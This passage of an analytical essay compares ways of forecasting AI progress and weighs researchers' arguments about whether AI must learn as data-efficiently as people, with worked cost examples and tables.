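Because of that omission, the forecast makes a strong, unstated assumption that developers can make up for a large shortage of web text by finding text elsewhere, writing it or learning more from what they have. In the 2.6-year example, training compute grows about 60-fold, so a developer who keeps to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters would need about eight times as much text, far more than the growth of the web will supply.

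The fixed-text experiments reduced the text needed by 5 to 13 times, which would be enough if the reduction held for trillions of tokens. But those methods use extra compute, so less of the 60-fold increase would go towards higher ability. A forecaster could account for this by limiting the supply of text and counting the compute used by each method of stretching it. The limit on text matters less if future gains come mostly from reinforcement learning, where models generate their own attempts.

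### Which trends have predicted better

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of forecasts based on efficiency trends with forecasts based on benchmark trends. The evidence is a handful of forecasts that erred for different reasons. Cotra's forecast, which depended on an efficiency rate, was probably much too slow. The AI Futures Project's early estimate of how fast task length would grow was also too slow. *AI 2027* was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, events that the scenario fits into a year would take about 18 months.

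Someone who extended TasteVal's efficiency trend from before December 2025 would have expected the multiplier to grow about 1.6-fold over the next ten months, whereas the later trend implies tenfold growth. The trend in final scores hardly changed, so extending it would have given a better forecast. But TasteVal is a single benchmark with eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn located the break in the efficiency trend after seeing the data.

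Efficiency forecasts are hard to compare fairly with task-length forecasts because they are so vague. Even if compute grows steadily, Epoch AI's range of 2× to 50× a year for efficiency gains puts a thousandfold gain in effective compute 1.3 to 3 years away. Efficiency forecasts also need a benchmark to convert effective compute into ability, so a forecast might fail because of the benchmark. Task-length forecasts can be checked against each new model, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

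A benchmark trend is probably the safer basis for forecasts of the next year or two, as long as training compute keeps growing at its recent rate. But the trend includes the effect of that growth, so it can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Forecasting that case requires an efficiency rate measured at constant compute, and the only ones available come from training runs far smaller than those of the leading companies.

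## Whether AI needs to learn as efficiently as people

Forecasters draw different conclusions from the gap in learning efficiency between people and AI. Some think human-level AI must be far away because nobody knows how to close the gap. Others think it could arrive suddenly, because the brain is proof that a much better way of learning exists. Others expect AI to take over a lot of work without ever learning as efficiently as a person.

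### A gap that nobody knows how to close

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000. Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data, which a large stock of slowly acquired skills cannot replace. The main example is AlphaStar, which Bouchard credits with 60,000 years of self-play, compared with a deliberately generous 23 years of practice for a human professional. On these figures, the person learns over 2,500 times as fast. Using the 13,300 years given in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* would lower the ratio to about 600.

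Developers have so far made up for slow learning with more data and compute, and Bouchard argues that this can't continue. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Many kinds of work also leave no records to train on. Therapists rarely record their sessions, and important negotiations happen behind closed doors. Work also changes. Some top StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because it had stopped learning, while opponents who met it repeatedly learned how to beat it.

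These are good reasons to doubt that today's methods will reach AGI just by scaling up, but they don't justify odds of 1,000 to 1. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six problems that researchers must solve first, and says that progress in basic science is hard to predict. If so, we can't confidently rule out a breakthrough. If the missing discoveries had even a 1% chance of arriving each year, the chance over seven years would be about 7%. Needing six separate discoveries would lower that, but some of the six, such as data efficiency and generalising to new situations, look like parts of one problem. Learning from video, another of the six, looks less hopeless since Aw and colleagues trained a model on recordings from children's head cameras.

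Bouchard's forecast also depends on a definition of AGI that requires it to learn as quickly as a person. AGI in this sense could be decades away while AI systems that learn more slowly transform the economy.

### The brain as proof of a better method

Byrnes agrees that current methods lack something fundamental, and has pointed out that this is compatible with Bouchard's view, but the two differ over what to expect next. Byrnes concludes that a compact and much better method must exist, because the brain learns from little data and its learning procedure has to fit in a small genome. He thinks that once researchers find this method, AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little warning.

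Byrnes also expects such an AI to need little hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what is needed and concludes that one gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes estimates that it has learned at most about 100 billion bits of information that can't be compressed further, or 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end card. Byrnes thinks one card might be enough for training as well. This low estimate is based mainly on how much computing the brain seems to do, and only partly on how little data it needs.

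The brain is strong evidence that a better method is possible, but it is no evidence about when anyone will find it. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time and still don't know its learning rule. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly after being feasible for years, but offers exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

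The claim that an AI could be trained on one card is weaker than the claim that it could run on one. An AI that runs at human speed would probably also learn at about that speed, so training it might take years or decades, and a developer in a hurry would use many cards. The memory estimate doesn't show that one card is enough for training either. Most of the brain's synapses may store little and still help it learn, in which case training would need a large network even if the finished AI could be small.

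### Known methods at a higher price

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* rejects both conclusions. It argues that unfair comparisons account for most of the gap, and that developers can close the rest with familiar tools such as world models, synthetic text, larger networks and learning that continues after release. These tools mostly save data by using more compute. The paper therefore predicts that training an AGI will take at least a thousand times more compute than the best gaming card could supply, but won't require a wholly new idea.

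Developers can use more compute to make up for having less data, but at the measured rate this takes far too much compute. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, ten times as much compute raised the data saving from 2.09× to 3.75×, a further factor of 1.8. At that rate, a saving of 100,000× would take about 10^17 times as much compute again. Better methods will reduce the compute needed, as they have in NanoGPT Slowrun, and the author is counting on several methods together. Even so, closing a gap of that size would take methods far better than any yet demonstrated, which is close to what Bouchard and Byrnes believe. The amount of compute that known methods need is also weak evidence against Byrnes, whose argument concerns a method that nobody has found.

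The author also argues that AI could automate many jobs quickly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people, because another copy of a trained model requires only the compute to run it.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

Dwarkesh Patel also argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that an AI company can afford wasteful training because it can use the trained model in billions of sessions. He imagines, by contrast, a person who has to read every public program on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who could afterwards work on only one project at a time.

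The saving depends on how often people need the skill before it goes out of date. Suppose again that teaching a model one skill costs $6 million. This is plausible, since Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build example financial models, and 100 bankers working 400 hours each would cost $6 million. If a person does the task for $50 and the model does it for $2 of computing, each use saves $48, so the training pays for itself after 125,000 uses. The tasks and numbers in the table are invented.

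| Task | Uses before the skill is out of date | Training cost per use | Total cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a common type of report | 1 billion | $0.006 | $2.01 |
| Checking a standard tax return | 10 million | $0.60 | $2.60 |
| Assessing an unusual insurance claim | 100,000 | $60 | $62 |
| Adjusting one factory's old machine | 2,000 | $3,000 | $3,002 |

At $50 a time, a person is cheaper for the insurance claim and the machine.

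A common task can also fall below break-even if its rules change often. Suppose people do a task a million times a year, and the developer has to repeat the training whenever the rules change. The total cost is $8 per use if they change once a year and $74 if they change every month. The developer breaks even only if each version of the rules lasts at least six and a half weeks. Retraining may also be too slow. If experts need three months to produce the examples, a model trained on them will always be out of date in a job whose rules change monthly.

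Better data efficiency would matter little for the most common tasks but a great deal for rare ones, because the model would break even after fewer uses. If it needed a hundredth of the examples and the cost fell in proportion, it would break even after 1,250 uses, and adjusting the old machine would cost $32.

The table probably overstates the cost of rare tasks, because it treats each one as a separate skill. Marosi and Antal found that a model can fill a gap in a familiar field with a small fraction of the data it would need from scratch, and for some tasks it may only need to read the manual. Patel notes that how much work is truly unfamiliar is a question about jobs rather than about AI. He thinks software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Higher demand would be little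 evidence about data efficiency, though, since he expects the increase to come largely from AI making engineers more useful.

### Leaving the problem to AI researchers

Patel says AI companies plan to handle work that keeps changing by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. This could work even though the automated researchers would themselves be inefficient learners, because an inefficient learner can become very good at a subject with plenty of data and quick feedback, and AI research may be such a subject.

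Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, defends this view in a 2026 interview with Patel, *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Developers can give a model many small research tasks, such as training a tiny language model faster or finding a bug planted in the training code, and score the results automatically. They can see partial success on these tasks, whereas mathematicians often can't tell how close they are to a proof. Greenblatt expects the skills to carry over to research on large models. The most likely exception is judgement about the biggest experiments, which a company can run only a few times.

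Patel objects that an AI trained this way still wouldn't know how to run a chip factory or persuade a president, because nobody can put such jobs in a training environment. Greenblatt replies that developers can train the ability to learn on the job by building a huge variety of environments in which a model has to make sense of an unfamiliar situation and improve from feedback. Greenblatt sees this ability beginning to appear in software work. In an hour, a leading model can understand a large program about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Models from early 2025 could perhaps match a person's understanding after a day. These comparisons are impressions rather than measurements, and a program is much easier to examine than a factory.

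In the interview, Greenblatt said he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that can outdo people in any job around 2033. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. The interview took place before METR's study of Anthropic, which found a larger speed-up than Greenblatt had expected.

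Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) extends the argument from AI research to the rest of the economy. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. A data-efficient method developed on digital tasks would therefore probably work on other tasks. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. That would be more than enough for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person. If an AI needed 1,000 times as much experience as a ten-year career provides, it would take 10,000 years of recordings, which 30,000 people could produce in four months.

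Forethought also describes a difficulty for its own view. Today's models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. If automated researchers invent a replacement, no such literature will exist, and they may understand their own invention less well than existing methods. Forethought doubts that this and other data shortages would more than double the time a software explosion takes, but it has no measurements for that figure. It also accepts that a lack of data on good research judgement could delay the automation of AI research. The TasteVal results are mixed on this point, since the best model chose experiments more efficiently than experts but Jaffe and Sherburn found no original components.

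Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that data efficiency would help with most work, because the necessary data doesn't exist. Programmers leave behind their code, while most other workers leave only descriptions of their work and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. AI researchers confined to a data centre would also struggle to tell whether a new learning method worked on real problems.

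But a new employee also starts without a record of the job and learns by doing it. An AI that learned as efficiently could do the same once a company put it to work. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible but argues that it will have to come through this kind of experience in the real economy. That would make progress slower and more visible than Greenblatt expects. Progress would also depend on whether businesses are willing to share what the AI learns, and Forethought notes that AI companies currently win customers by promising never to train on their data.

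### Proofs without examples, and robots

Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. AI results in mathematics have since refuted this. For example, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved a longstanding open problem. In the interview with Greenblatt, Patel suggests that AI found a counterexample to a major conjecture by combining fields that no one person knew well enough. Greenblatt says models have also proved interesting conjectures with new constructions and ways of looking at a problem.

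Nobody could have given the models a worked example of these results, because no one had found them before. But the models had trained on an enormous amount of mathematics and could make many attempts, so their success doesn't mean they had become efficient learners. A computer can also check a proof step by step, so a failed attempt uses only compute. The results show that even an inefficient learner can find new mathematics under those conditions.

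Robotics lacks most of these advantages, since retrying a task a million times on a real robot is expensive. Patel points out that a person can learn within hours to operate a humanoid robot or a robot arm by remote control. The machines can therefore do useful work, but they lack a model that can run them as well as a person does.

AI therefore doesn't need to match people's data efficiency to surpass them where it can make many attempts and a computer can check the answers. It is unclear how much of AI research is like this. Patel said in the interview that AI had settled specific conjectures but had not founded a new theory on the scale of group theory, and he worried that finding a new way to learn might take that kind of originality. Greenblatt thinks machine learning is a shallower field, where the important ideas are easy to explain once someone has found them and most of the difficulty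 is in getting the details right. The history of the transformer and of scaling laws fits this description, but the search for the brain's learning rule, which nobody has found, does not.

### How long the gap would take to close at a steady rate

If the data a model needs falls by a factor of g each year, a 100,000-fold gap will close in ln 100,000 / ln g years. This estimate assumes a steady rate of improvement, which may not hold.

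| Yearly improvement | Where the rate comes from | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Better recipes in Patel and Han's experiment, converted to text | Over 100 |
| 1.5× | An assumption | 28 |
| 1.6× to 2.3× | Dorner's trend for Atari games | 14 to 25 |
| 3× | The usual estimate for compute efficiency | 10 |

None of these is an established rate of improvement in the data efficiency of language models. Patel and Han compared recipes without limiting the amount of text. Dorner's programs each learned a single game from scratch. The 3× figure measures savings in compute, some of which came from better text. Forethought is optimistic that AI researchers will solve the problem, but says it is unclear how much, if at all, the data efficiency of training language models has improved.

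The 100,000-fold gap isn't fixed either. It compares total amounts of text, so it would double if developers trained on twice as much, even if their models learned just as well from each token. And if Byrnes is right, one discovery could close most of the gap at once, whatever the earlier rate of progress.
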